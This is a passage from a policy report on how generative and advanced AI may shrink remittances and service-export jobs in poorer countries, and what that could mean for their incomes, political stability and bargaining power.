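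The test is weakest for the countries most relevant to this report. The database of Kruse and colleagues includes Nepal and Lesotho, which both depend heavily on remittances. But neither it nor Rodrik's main data covers any of the eight economies in the first section's table, which include Tajikistan and Samoa. Several of those eight never had many factory jobs, or lost them for reasons unrelated to technology, and people went abroad partly because of this. These countries already rely on migration rather than manufacturing, so automation abroad could leave them with neither, even if it did not affect factories at home.

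## AI and the export of services

People in poorer countries can earn money from richer ones by exporting services, as well as by working in export factories or emigrating. An agent in Manila can answer calls from customers in Ohio, and a programmer in Bangalore can maintain software for a German bank. Generative AI can do some of this work, so these jobs could be at risk sooner than migrants' manual jobs.

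### Foreign customers, jobs at home

A call center needs reliable electricity, a fast internet connection and people who speak the customers' language, but not a port. Its workers don't need visas, and they avoid the recruitment fees and years away from their children that migration often involves. They earn less than they would in the United States, which is why American firms hire them, but usually more than they would in other jobs open to them at home.

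In the Philippines, business process outsourcing and information technology services employed about 1.9 million people and brought in $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The country received $41.6 billion in remittances that year. The two sums are not fully comparable, because outsourcing revenue also pays for offices, imported software and foreign owners' profits, while remittances go straight to families.

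India's industry is much larger than the Philippines'. Its trade association, Nasscom, estimated revenue of about $283 billion and 5.8 million employees for the year to March 2025. Roughly four fifths of the revenue came from exports, which were about one and a half times as large as India's remittances. India specializes in software and IT services, and the Philippines in call centers. In *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?*, a World Bank case study, Bjurman Bergman and Wang (2025) report that women hold about 54% of the Philippine BPO jobs and 34% of the Indian IT jobs.

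The poorest countries export few digitally delivered services. In 2023 the 44 least developed countries together accounted for 0.2% of the world total, or about $8.5 billion, while the Philippines alone accounted for 0.7%. Most of the 44 lack reliable power, fast internet or enough people with the right skills. Uzbekistan, which sends many workers to Russia, has started to build an outsourcing industry. By the time countries at this stage have trained their workers, foreign firms may no longer need them.

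### Premature de-professionalization

In *Generative AI*, another World Bank study, Liu (2024) warns that AI could shrink skilled service jobs before poor countries have built them up. Liu calls this "premature de-professionalization", by analogy with premature deindustrialization.

The argument is based on a model with four sectors: farming, manufacturing, high-skill services and low-skill services. High-skill services are IT, finance and professional work such as engineering. All other services, even schools and hospitals, count as low-skill because they use less digital technology and are hard to sell abroad.

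As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on high-skill services, which creates jobs. But AI makes each worker in these services more productive, so jobs can disappear even if output doesn't fall, as they did in rich countries' factories.

In Liu's simulations, the share of jobs in high-skill services rises and then levels off or falls, as manufacturing's share did. With AI, the peak comes earlier and at lower incomes, and more people end up in low-skill services. By 2010, some rich countries had about 20% of their workers in high-skill services, while the share in most poorer countries was very small and hardly growing. A small country that adopts AI quickly could still become good at exporting high-skill services, but one that adopts it slowly could be left exporting commodities, with most of its people in farming and low-skill services.

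The simulated gains in income are small. If AI increases productivity growth in high-skill services by half and changes nothing else, real income after 100 years is 2.4% higher than without AI. Income is 19% higher if AI raises productivity in all four sectors, and 28% higher if it also leads to new products that change what people want to buy. Advanced AI could raise productivity much faster than Liu assumed, which would make both the gains and the job losses larger.

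Liu's model leaves out purchases between firms, such as an American bank hiring an Indian software company. This is a serious gap for outsourcing, and Liu acknowledges that the model may underestimate demand for high-skill services as a result. The model's categories also fit India better than the Philippines, because official statistics usually count call centers as administrative services, which are outside Liu's high-skill group.

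### Fewer job listings in South Asia

In an early test for its South Asia report, the World Bank (2025) used a database of 28 million job listings from 2020 to 2025 and found that generative AI had reduced monthly listings by around 20% in the most exposed white-collar occupations where AI could readily replace the worker. Business services and IT had the largest relative losses, and entry-level workers were among the hardest hit. *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* describes the database, and the *World Development Report 2026* repeats the 20% figure.

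The 20% applies only to exposed occupations where AI could replace the worker, such as call center agents, and not to those where it is more likely to help, such as doctors. About 7% of South Asian jobs are replaceable in this sense, compared with 15% in other emerging markets.

The South Asian result looks much worse than the average for poorer countries, where the fall in such listings was small and not statistically significant. The difference is plausible because South Asia, and India in particular, has an unusually large industry that does office work for foreign firms.

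The *World Development Report* also compares three kinds of employer, using data on 196,202 firms. Local firms have their headquarters in South Asia and no foreign customers. Foreign affiliates belong to multinational companies based elsewhere. Suppliers are firms that already had foreign customers before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Across all firms, listings fell by 1.6% when AI exposure was at the 75th percentile instead of the 25th. This figure is much smaller than 20% because it compares moderately high with moderately low exposure, while the 20% is for the worst-affected occupations.

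Hiring slowed more among firms with foreign ties than among local ones. The World Bank suggests that a multinational can easily move an automated task to another country, whereas local firms have been slower to adopt AI. If so, some of the lost work has in effect returned to rich countries, where software now does it.

Another possible explanation is that technology companies around the world cut back on hiring in 2022 and 2023, when interest rates rose and the pandemic boom ended. A multinational that froze recruitment everywhere would have advertised fewer jobs in Bangalore even if AI had replaced nobody. The occupations most exposed to AI are often the ones technology companies hire for, so the two causes are hard to separate.

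The estimates can also mislead readers about the number of jobs. *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge, 2026) gives a related estimate comparing BPO occupations with other occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. In such a comparison, BPO listings could grow by 10% and still show a 20% loss if other listings grew by 37.5% (1.10 / 1.375 = 0.80).

### More revenue, slower hiring

The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that employment in the Philippine industry was still growing. In June, the contact centers' association counted 1.68 million full-time employees, an increase of 4% (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). The industry as a whole was aiming for 1.97 million jobs and $42 billion in export revenue (Ayeng, 2026, *IBPAP finalizing 2026 growth forecast*).

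Job listings can fall while employment rises, because listings reflect hiring, not the total number of people at work. Suppose an outsourcing firm has 1,000 employees, of whom 300 leave each year, and it hires 400. Its staff grows by 10%. If AI leads it to hire 20% fewer people, it takes on 320 and still grows by 2%. Nobody is laid off, but 80 graduates who would have been hired have to look elsewhere. The firm would shrink if it cut hiring by more than 25%.

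There are signs of such a slowdown in the Philippines. In *The Philippine Paradox*, Ammachchi (2026) describes rising revenue from service exports alongside slower job growth. Jack Madrid, the outgoing head of the industry association, said its strategy had shifted from adding staff to developing AI skills and more valuable services (Newsbytes.PH, 2026, *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push*). In July 2026 the association cut its 2028 forecasts for both revenue and jobs, according to 菲律宾商报 (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper in Manila. The association now expects revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion (Quiambao, 2026, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*), which would mean growth of 2.7% to 8.1% a year from the 2025 level.

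Revenue and hiring have diverged in India too. Ohnsorge's charts show that Indian exports of computer services surged up to mid-2025. The region's BPO firms hired less during the same period. AI may have let existing staff do more work, so export revenue alone is a poor measure of how many families the industry supports.

Bjurman Bergman and Wang interviewed 40 service exporters in the Philippines and Uzbekistan, along with 20 workers. Most described AI as a help rather than a competitor, and firms said job losses had so far been modest and had affected junior and less skilled workers most. These firms have good reason to reassure clients and recruits, and industry bodies in both countries helped arrange the research, but the firms' answers are consistent with the job totals.

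The evidence is also getting old, because the South Asian listings stop in March 2025 and AI agents, which carry out whole tasks with little supervision, have improved much since then. A chatbot that suggests replies makes call center workers faster, but an agent that handles the entire call can replace them. Countries with many unemployed graduates have the most to lose. The World Bank names Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, which have all tried to become regional centers for service exports.

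### How AI could help people sell services abroad

AI could also let many more people do this kind of work. A bookkeeper in Honduras who speaks only Spanish can't easily work for a firm in Texas today, but good machine translation would let her do so and earn dollars without emigrating.

AI assistance also helps inexperienced workers catch up. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, at a company that gave them an AI assistant. Output per agent rose by 15%, and the least experienced gained most. The agents' written English also improved. But the company would need 15% more work to keep all its agents busy.

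Research is divided on whether AI leads rich countries to buy more services from poorer ones. The World Bank cites Stapleton and O'Kane (2021), who found that offshoring of services increased because firms that used AI became more productive and grew. Bastos and Nayyar (2026) found no measurable effect on American trade in services, and Betai and Chen (2026) found that generative AI reduced outsourcing through online platforms. Stapleton and O'Kane's study predates ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about current AI. Betai and Chen studied platform work, which clients can stop buying almost at once, whereas a bank may have a contract with its outsourcing company for years.

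The World Trade Organization estimates that AI could increase global trade by 34% to 37% by 2040, partly by reducing language barriers. That estimate covers goods as well as services, and much of the increase could go to countries that make chips and other equipment for AI. Cross-border digital services have been growing fast, but the World Bank notes that nobody has yet shown that AI is the cause.

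Translation would also increase competition. If language no longer matters, an American firm can choose among bookkeepers in a hundred countries, and their pay could fall. Software that can translate the Honduran bookkeeper's messages may soon be able to do the bookkeeping too.

### Paying foreign suppliers of AI agents

Poorer countries both buy and sell office work. An accounting firm in São Paulo can replace some of its clerks with AI agents from an American supplier. The firm saves money, but part of what its Brazilian clients pay then leaves the country. Levy Yeyati works out when this makes the country as a whole worse off.

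His model, published in November 2026, has three sectors. Tradable firms sell goods or services on the world market, while local services such as accounting are sold only at home. AI agents can do some of the tasks in both. The third sector, which includes care, needs people for every task. Displaced workers push wages down until they reach the lowest pay people will accept. After that, further automation reduces paid hours.

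The price of an agent depends on the supplier's bargaining share, ζ, which is the part of the potential saving that the supplier keeps:

price of agent = ζ × cost of human worker + (1 − ζ) × supplier's cost

Suppose a task costs $10 when a person does it and $1 when the supplier's AI agent does it. The supplier charges $2.35 if ζ is 0.15 and $6.94 if ζ is 0.66. Even if the agent cost nothing to run, the price would be at least ζ times $10.

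Brazil has to pay the supplier in foreign currency, which in this model comes from exports. An exporter that uses agents helps to cover this payment, because its costs fall and it can sell more abroad. The accounting firm's clients are still Brazilian, so its use of agents brings in no extra dollars. The country has to spend some of its existing export earnings on those agents, which leaves less income at home. Once wages are at the floor, wider use of agents in local services lowers national income in the model, unless exports grow for some other reason or agents get cheaper for exporters.

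Value added at constant prices (roughly, what the country produces minus the agents it buys) can still rise if agents are cheap enough. With Brazil's figures, an agent must cost less than about 15% as much as the human worker in local services, or less than about 66% as much in a tradable firm. The price can't fall below the supplier's share of the human cost, so value added must fall if that share is above the threshold for that sector.

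| | Local services | Tradable firms |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Mexico | 0.17 | 0.45 |

Levy Yeyati also calculates how much tradable output must grow to keep national income from falling. In Brazil, local services receive 0.354 of household spending and tradables 0.364, and tasks account for 0.494 of local services' revenue. If agents took over half of these tasks and none in tradable firms, the required output would be

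1 + (0.354 / 0.364) × 0.494 × 0.5 ≈ 1.24

times its original level, an increase of 24%.

The model doesn't include remittances, but it does include other money from abroad, and remittances would have a similar effect. With Brazil's figures and wages at the floor, each extra dollar from abroad supports about $2.75 of spending before any use of agents (1 / 0.364), as families buy local services and the people who provide them spend their pay. If foreign agents did half of the tasks in local services, the same dollar would support only about $2.20, because more of the money would go abroad each time it was spent. A remittance-dependent economy could therefore lose local income even if migrants sent as much as before.

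People may be able to buy more with less income if agents make accounting and other local services cheaper. The result also requires the wage floor, because cheaper agents increase the country's output if everyone who loses work quickly finds another job at lower pay.

The thresholds are rough because they use accounts from 2014 and nobody has measured the shares that AI suppliers keep. The basic model also assumes that firms spend a fixed part of their revenue on each task. In that case, a firm that can get an agent for a quarter of a clerk's cost buys four times as much work and sends as much money abroad as it would if agents were expensive. Many firms would presumably keep some of the savings instead. When Levy Yeyati relaxes this assumption, countries can still gain or lose, but the thresholds change.

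Competition between AI suppliers would help buyers, since a firm that can switch to a rival doesn't have to accept a high price. But if few Brazilians still train as accountants, going back to human workers becomes expensive, and a supplier without close rivals can charge more when the contract is renewed.

For India and the Philippines, the higher threshold for tradable firms is encouraging, because their outsourcing companies can use agents to win more foreign business. But their clients can also buy agents directly, which would push down the price of outsourced work. In the model with Brazil's figures, once wages are at the floor, a 1% fall in the price of all tradables lowers national income by about 2.4%.

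### Growth based on domestic services

Even before AI, service exports employed only a small share of workers in exporting countries. India's technology industry, the most successful of its kind, employs only about 1% of the country's workers. Rodrik's advice to concentrate on services for local customers was already part of *A New Growth Strategy for Developing Nations* (2024), which he wrote with Joseph Stiglitz. They expected export industries to employ too few people, partly because rich countries had become more protectionist.

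They propose that governments invest in the green transition and in services that employ many people, such as shops, restaurants, transport and care. Governments would work with firms to find out what holds those firms back, try different kinds of support and keep what works.

Generative AI could help, because much of this work is physical and the tools would assist workers more often than replace them. But access to a chatbot is not enough. The World Bank describes a study of small businesses in Kenya in which an AI business adviser improved the results of firms that were already doing well and made weaker firms do worse. The weaker firms' owners tended to follow generic advice that didn't suit their business.

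Levy Yeyati's model adds a reason to care how local firms use AI. A shopkeeper who pays a few dollars a month for AI bookkeeping help sends little money abroad, but an insurance company that replaces its claims department with foreign AI agents sends much more and has no foreign customers to earn it back from.

Output per worker in low-skill services has also grown slowly, rising by only 0.4% a year between 1950 and 2010 in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, according to Liu. At that rate, it would take more than 170 years to double. Rodrik and Stiglitz's strategy would have to raise growth to about 2% a year to double it in 35 years.

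## Remittances, unrest and the stability of states under advanced AI

Countries that lose one source of foreign income can often turn to another. Advanced AI, which could do most paid work, including research, might shrink several sources at once: migrants' wages, factory exports and office work for foreign clients. Some writers fear that this would destabilize poorer countries. Their combined argument has five steps, each depending on the ones before it.

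| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Advanced AI reduces demand for migrants and for poorer countries' exports | Strong for office work; for manual work it depends on robots |
| 2. Families' incomes and the supply of foreign currency fall | Strong, if the first step happens |
| 3. The government cannot replace the money | Fairly strong for the most dependent countries |
| 4. Unrest follows, and some states fail | Mixed; studies disagree even about the direction |
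| 5. Other countries become involved | Strong for civil wars, weak for milder unrest |

The whole sequence is less likely than any single step. If each step had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five happening in a given country would be 17% (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). But IFAD counts 23 remittance-dependent economies, and if each had an independent 5% chance of state failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 69%. These percentages are only illustrations, but the argument could hold for a few countries even if it is wrong about most.

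### Lost income and the government's budget

Advanced AI could, almost by definition, replace office workers. Replacing manual workers is less certain because it also requires robots, and until those arrived, richer customers might even hire more migrants. The Philippines could therefore lose call center jobs years before Filipino maids and sailors lost theirs, while Tajikistan might lose very little at first.

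Remittances bring in an estimated 56% of Honduras's foreign currency, which the country uses to pay for imports. If remittances fell by 28%, as in the first section's example, Honduras would lose about 16% of that currency.

In that example, a country with a GDP of $15 billion loses $840 million a year in remittances. If its government collects 20% of GDP in taxes, or $3 billion, replacing the lost remittances would take 28% of its revenue. Revenue would also fall, by $126 million a year if families had spent all the remittances on goods with a 15% sales tax. The government could borrow for a year or two, but if the loss were permanent, it would need permanent help from abroad.

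Some governments are also giving up taxes they may later need. India has promised foreign cloud and data center companies a tax holiday until 2047, and Uzbekistan offers tax exemptions and cheaper electricity for AI and data centers. The World Bank warns that countries competing for these investments could take on much of the risk while the companies collect much of the return.

### Remittances and civil war

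Governments can sometimes buy off potential rebels with welfare payments, but in an economic crisis they have less money for this. Regan and Frank (2014), in *Migrant remittances and the onset of civil war*, argue that money from relatives abroad can then have the same effect. In data for 152 countries from 1980 to 2005, they found that a significant increase in remittances during a crisis can lower the risk of civil war.

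Remittances can protect a country from a crisis at home. A drought in Nepal does not reduce wages in Qatar, so migrants can send more money when their families need it. Automation in Qatar would remove this protection because the crisis would come from the fall in remittances.

Cause and effect are hard to establish with such data. War drives people abroad, where they start sending money home, but it also closes the banks that handle transfers. Civil wars are also rare. If one begins in 1 or 2 of every 100 country-years, 152 countries over 26 years provide only 40 to 80 cases. Even if the risk doubled from 2% to 4% a year, about two thirds of the affected countries would still have had no civil war after ten years.

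Remittances can also pay for rebellion. Johnson (2014), in *Emigrants and the Onset of Civil War*, found that remittances make civil war more likely by funding challenges that governments find hard to anticipate. Members of the Tamil diaspora, for example, sent money to support the rebels in Sri Lanka. Because national totals mix support for families with support for fighters, Bonadio, Levchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Feeding the Tigers*, had to develop a method to infer which transfers to the country were likely to benefit the rebels.

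The effect of remittances on terrorism may also depend on the political system. Crisman-Cox and Park (2024), in *Remittances, terrorism, and democracy*, argue that in democracies remittances help groups take part in legitimate politics, which makes terrorism less attractive. Autocracies offer fewer legal ways to oppose the government, so remittances may lead to more terrorism there.

A loss of remittances could therefore make both families more desperate and rebels poorer. Regan and Frank's result is probably more relevant to automation, because it is about crises and most migrants support relatives rather than armed groups.

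### Do remittances help dictators?

The two best-known bodies of research on this question reach opposite conclusions. Ahmed (2012), in *The Perils of Unearned Foreign Income*, studied 97 countries from 1975 to 2004 and found that foreign aid and remittances help autocratic governments stay in power. Aid goes directly into the government's budget. Remittances help indirectly. When families use them to pay for health care and schooling, the government can spend less on these services and more on its supporters.

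In *The Political Economy of Unearned Foreign Income*, Ahmed (2017) used oil prices to estimate the causal effect of aid and remittances on whether governments stayed in power. When oil was expensive, the Gulf states gave more aid to poorer Muslim countries and hired more of their workers. During the boom of 1974 to 1984, these countries received 6% to 10% of GDP more in aid and remittances than comparable non-Muslim countries. An additional 1% of GDP in aid and remittances reduced a government's chance of losing office in a given year by about 5 percentage points.

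The direction of Ahmed's result is more credible than its size, because an effect that large cannot have held for the whole boom. It would have cut a ruler's annual chance of losing office by 28 to 46 percentage points, but a ruler who lasts ten years on average has only about a 10% chance of losing office in any one year.

In *Migration and Democracy*, Escribà-Folch, Meseguer and Wright (2022) found that remittances undermine dictatorships. They used data on countries around the world, data on individuals, and case studies of Senegal and Cambodia. They argue that a family with money from abroad depends less on the ruling party's handouts and can join a protest without fearing the loss of a state job or benefit.

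In *Migrant remittances*, Salcedo (2025) reports a talk in which Wright described how remittances affect elections. Turnout should fall in swing districts, because the ruling party's local brokers can no longer buy as many votes. In opposition strongholds, the money encourages people to protest. Wright's examples were Mexico, where the ruling party lost the presidency in 2000 after seven decades, and Burkina Faso, where protests forced out Blaise Compaoré in 2014. Burkina Faso then had two military coups in 2022, so the fall of a dictator does not always lead to stable democracy.

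### How both findings can be true

Suppose a ruling party gives $40 worth of food to each of 600 poor voters, who vote for it in return. Then 200 of them start receiving money from abroad and no longer need the food. The party loses up to 200 votes but saves $8,000. If other voters cost $100 each, it can replace only 80 votes and may lose the next election. But it could also give the $8,000 to army officers and cancel the election.

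Remittances can thus increase the money a government has to spend and reduce the number of people who depend on the government. Which effect is larger may depend on how the regime stays in power. *Remittances and democratization* (Escribà-Folch, Meseguer and Wright, 2015) argues that regimes based on a ruling party are especially vulnerable to the second effect, because they survive by distributing benefits widely. The regimes Ahmed uses as examples, King Hussein's Jordan and the military dictatorships of Bangladesh and Pakistan, could rely on a smaller group of supporters.

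The studies also measure different flows of money. Ahmed's estimate for survival in office combines aid and remittances. Wright, interviewed for Democracy Paradox's *Joseph Wright and Abel Escribà-Folch on Migration's Potential to Topple Dictatorships* (2022), stressed that financial flows strengthen whoever controls them, whether governments or citizens. If aid helps rulers more than remittances hurt them, the two combined would still help rulers stay in office.

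Ahmed estimates the effect of remittances separately, using oil prices and each country's distance from Mecca. Remittances increased corruption and shifted government spending from welfare to the salaries of state employees. But countries near Mecca probably also received more Gulf aid when oil was expensive, so this method may not fully separate the effects of remittances from those of aid. Ahmed's explanation also assumes that families accept paying for services the government used to provide, when they might prefer to keep a public clinic and spend their remittances on something else.

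### What happens to a ruler when the money stops

If Ahmed is right, a fall in remittances would make autocrats less secure. He and Eric Werker found that after the Gulf's aid boom ended in the mid-1980s, the poorer Muslim countries became 11 percentage points more likely to be in a civil war, while non-Muslim aid recipients became slightly more stable. The study is about aid, but remittances to these countries fell in the same period and may have contributed to the increase in civil war.

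If Escribà-Folch and his coauthors are right, the state would survive a fall in remittances, but its citizens would be less free. Dictators would be more secure because families would need the ruling party again and protesters would have less to live on.

However, a ruler needs money to win those families back, and tax revenue would be falling too. In the example above, the party could regain its 200 voters only if it could still afford the food. A poor autocracy with no other income could therefore become unstable under either theory, while a ruler with mines, oil or a generous foreign ally could become stronger.

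AI could also make repression easier. The World Bank warns that where courts and other institutions don't restrain governments, AI helps them spread propaganda and watch their citizens. A ruler who can identify every protester needs fewer loyal supporters, so unrest could grow without removing the ruler from power.

Past losses of remittances give only limited support to the fear that states will fail. Tajikistan's government survived both Russian recessions, and Lesotho is still a functioning state after losing most of its mining jobs. But these losses were temporary or confined to one industry, whereas advanced AI might permanently affect many industries.

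### Foreign robots, crime and votes in Mexico

Boix and colleagues believe theirs is the first systematic study of how automation abroad affects society and politics in poorer countries. They compared Mexican commuting zones with different levels of exposure to American industrial robots, and measured violent organized crime and presidential votes. They did not study riots, coups or the collapse of government.

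Zones with exposure one standard deviation higher had 0.25 more homicides per 10,000 people. Drug-related crime and human trafficking were also more common, but property crime was not. Boix and colleagues conclude that people who lost legal work joined criminal organizations for the pay, rather than turning to crime out of despair.

The most exposed cities include Ciudad Juárez, Tijuana and Reynosa, which have many export factories and are valuable to drug smugglers because they are on the US border. Boix and colleagues controlled for differences between eight regions of Mexico, and found a similar pattern in news reports of organized crime from 2000 to 2018. But violence between drug cartels escalated in several border cities during those years, so some of the apparent effect of robots may be due to location.

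Voters in zones exposed to automation gave more support to Claudia Sheinbaum, the left-wing candidate who won Mexico's presidency in 2024, and less to the candidate of the traditional parties. The share of spoiled ballots did not change. So people harmed by automation seem to have expressed their discontent through an ordinary election, which is very different from state failure.

Boix and colleagues cite similar findings about other losses of income. Civil violence increased in Colombia's coffee regions when coffee prices collapsed in the late 1990s, and crime increased in the Brazilian regions most affected by tariff cuts. Colombia already had a civil war and Mexico already had cartels, so these results are better evidence about places where armed groups are ready to recruit than about Samoa or Tonga.

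Bhattarai and Adhikari (2026), in *Automation, Migration, and Development*, extend the Mexican study's argument about export factories to migrants from South Asia and North Africa. They describe automation as a shock that reduces demand for migrants while making work at home less secure. In their account, young people then compete for too few jobs in crowded cities, and digital media help them organize. The article uses comparisons between regions to develop a framework, but doesn't estimate how much unrest automation causes.

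Nepal shows why such an estimate would be difficult. In September 2025, protests led by young people brought down the government after it blocked major social media sites. Many of the protesters were angry about corruption and the lack of jobs, as this account would predict. But remittances to Nepal were rising at the time, so automation abroad can't have caused the protests by reducing remittances.

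### Refugees, migrants and foreign armies

Emigration itself may reduce conflict in the countries people leave. *Emigration as a Pacifying Force* (Preotu, 2016) analyzed data on 117 countries and found that developing countries had significantly less conflict when more of their people moved to developed ones. If automation or stricter visa rules kept potential migrants at home, a country could lose this benefit as well as the remittances they would have sent.

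People might instead try to leave without a visa, but automation would affect that decision too. Suppose a Honduran earns $3,000 a year at home and could earn $20,000 in Houston, and the journey costs $8,000. If he has a 90% chance of finding work there, his expected gain is $15,000 a year, and he would recover the cost of the journey in about six months. If automation cuts his chance to 30%, the expected gain falls to $3,000 a year, and recovering the cost would take almost three years. If his income at home also fell by half, it would take less than two.

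Automation could increase emigration by making life at home worse, or reduce it by eliminating the jobs people migrate for. But refugees from a civil war leave whether or not they expect to find work. Most stay in neighboring countries, which are often poor and may depend on remittances themselves.

Civil wars also often draw in foreign armies. Patrick Regan, who wrote the study of remittances with Frank, counted outside military intervention in 97 of 150 civil wars since the Second World War. Less violent crises can draw them in too. When a disputed election led to unrest in Lesotho in 1998, South Africa and Botswana sent troops. The loss of mining jobs may have added to the discontent, but nobody has shown that it caused the crisis.

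### What a country can bargain with

Countries that send workers abroad have some power over the countries that need those workers. In 2018 the Philippines stopped its citizens from taking new jobs in Kuwait after a Filipina maid was found murdered there. Within months, Kuwait signed an agreement on the protection of domestic workers. If Kuwaiti families could have bought household robots, the ban would have mattered little to them, and the Philippines would have had much less influence.

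The AI Frontiers commentary makes a similar argument about countries with no important part in producing AI. A country without AI companies may lose its advantage in cheap labor and gain nothing to replace it, whereas the United States, for example, could tax its AI companies to support workers who lose their jobs. This is plausible, though the commentary has no data on remittances or on how governments have negotiated.

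Poorer countries may keep other kinds of influence. In 2016 the European Union promised Turkey €6 billion to support refugees there, in a deal meant to keep them from traveling on to Greece. A country that can no longer export workers might similarly be paid to stop people from leaving. The money would go to its government, however, rather than to the families who had lost remittances.

Some developing countries also have minerals that AI companies need. The World Bank doubts that the minerals will give these countries much power, because most lack the plants to process what they mine. Their data are also attractive to AI companies, but are often scattered among government agencies and divided among many languages.

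Once a data center is built, the host country can gain bargaining power because the owner can't move it. The government can then raise taxes or renegotiate the price of electricity. Economists call this shift the obsolescing bargain. Companies expect it, so they may ask for better terms at the start, commit for a shorter time or invest elsewhere.

### Dependence on a few AI suppliers

Many countries that rely on foreign employers for remittances will also rely on foreign companies for AI. A few economies control the most advanced chips, data centers and models. Even open-weight models, which anyone can download, have to run on chips or cloud services that mostly come from these economies. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2018, and China has introduced export controls on rare earth elements.

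The United States and China also offer incentives. An American program launched in 2025 promotes exports of complete packages of AI hardware, software and services to allies. China's Digital Silk Road has financed networks, data centers and undersea cables since 2015.

Trade can influence a country's choice of AI supplier even if nobody makes a threat. Developing countries in Latin America send about 45% of their goods exports to the United States. The United States is also Honduras's main source of remittances and decides how many Hondurans to deport. A Honduran government that preferred Chinese AI would have to consider all of this.

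The dispute over genetically modified crops is a precedent. The European Union wanted stricter rules than the United States, and the World Bank notes that countries with closer ties to the European Union tended to ratify an international agreement on genetically modified organisms early, while those closer to the United States tended to ratify it later or not at all.

The Bank sees a similar pattern in Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in 2025 to secure supply chains for AI. Its 14 signatories include India and the Philippines, two of the largest recipients of remittances, and most signatories have defense and trade ties with the United States. But the comparison covers only countries that signed. Many countries that did not sign also trade heavily with the United States, and some signatories may simply have wanted investment.

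Few countries can realistically build everything at home instead. An African alliance has set up a $60 billion fund for AI, according to AI Frontiers. The largest American cloud companies will spend roughly ten times as much in 2026 alone, if their AI investment reaches the 2% of American GDP that the World Bank reports. A national data center would still need foreign chips, and if a foreign cloud company ran it, foreign law could apply to that company. A company can escape local opposition by building in another country, which is harder for a government to do.

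The World Bank recommends that most countries buy AI from several suppliers, make sure the systems work together, use open models and negotiate jointly with similar countries. This would make it harder for one supplier to raise prices or cut off access, but it would not replace lost wages from abroad.

### Could cheap AI make up for lost remittances?

The most hopeful reply to the argument is that advanced AI would make poorer countries richer even if their workers lost jobs abroad. These countries can adopt AI for far less than it costs to develop, and it could provide skills they lack, such as radiology, where shortages are worst in the poorest countries. A family that can get an accurate diagnosis at a local clinic no longer needs money from abroad to see a specialist in the capital.

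Whether this would be enough depends on prices. Suppose a family gets 40% of its income from abroad and its remittances fall by 28%. Its income falls by 11.2%, so prices would have to fall by the same percentage to leave it as well off. If only half of what it buys gets cheaper, those prices would have to fall by about 22%.

Families spend most of their remittances on necessities such as food and shelter, which chatbots do little to make cheaper. Robots that farm and build could do more. If robots replaced Honduran builders in Houston, they might eventually make houses in Honduras cheaper too, but probably after a long delay. A remittance-dependent economy would be in the most danger during that delay, when migrants had lost their wages but necessities at home were not yet cheaper.

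Faster growth in rich countries could also increase their demand for things AI can't easily supply. Americans might buy more Honduran coffee or take holidays on Honduran beaches more often. These exports would bring in foreign currency, but the money might not reach the families that had received remittances.

Cheap access to AI is not certain either. Open models help keep prices down, but the World Bank reports that their share of notable new models has been falling since 2020.

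### Sharing the gains between countries

If advanced AI made the world much richer, a small part of the gains could compensate the countries that lost income. A 28% fall in total remittances to low- and middle-income countries would cost them about $204 billion a year at the 2025 level. By IFAD's comparison, that is more than all the foreign aid they receive, but it would be only 20% of AI profits if those reached $1 trillion a year.

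AI companies could voluntarily adopt a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Researchers in Oxford proposed the idea in 2020. Companies might accept it early, because the promise costs little while such profits seem unlikely. But their boards and shareholders would have to consent, and a company that signed would worry about rivals that did not.

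Governments could instead tax the companies and send part of the money abroad. The American and Chinese governments would make the most important decisions, because most of the leading AI companies are based in their countries. In the United States, Congress would have to pass the tax and then keep voting to spend the revenue on foreigners, when many Americans might also have lost their jobs.

Other governments would have to cooperate too, or companies could move their profits to countries that did not take part. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies. In 2025 the G7, a group of large rich economies, agreed to exempt American companies from the main provisions of that agreement after the United States threatened to retaliate.

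A poorer country could also tax the AI services that foreign companies sell there, without US approval. Canada planned a similar tax on digital services but dropped it in June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks. Honduras depends even more on the United States and would find it harder to resist US pressure. Several countries acting together might have a better chance.

Rich countries may find it easier to give away AI services than money. Serving an additional user costs an AI company little, and free access to medical or teaching software would not require a large new tax. But this access would not provide the foreign currency that Honduran importers need to buy fuel.

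The research on dictators also matters for how payments are made. Remittances go to families, whereas aid usually goes through governments. Ahmed found that aid and remittances combined help autocrats stay in power, and payments to governments could do the same. Payments straight to people's phones or bank accounts would work more like remittances, but the recipients' government would have to allow them. A ruler who keeps power by deciding which families get help would have good reason to refuse.
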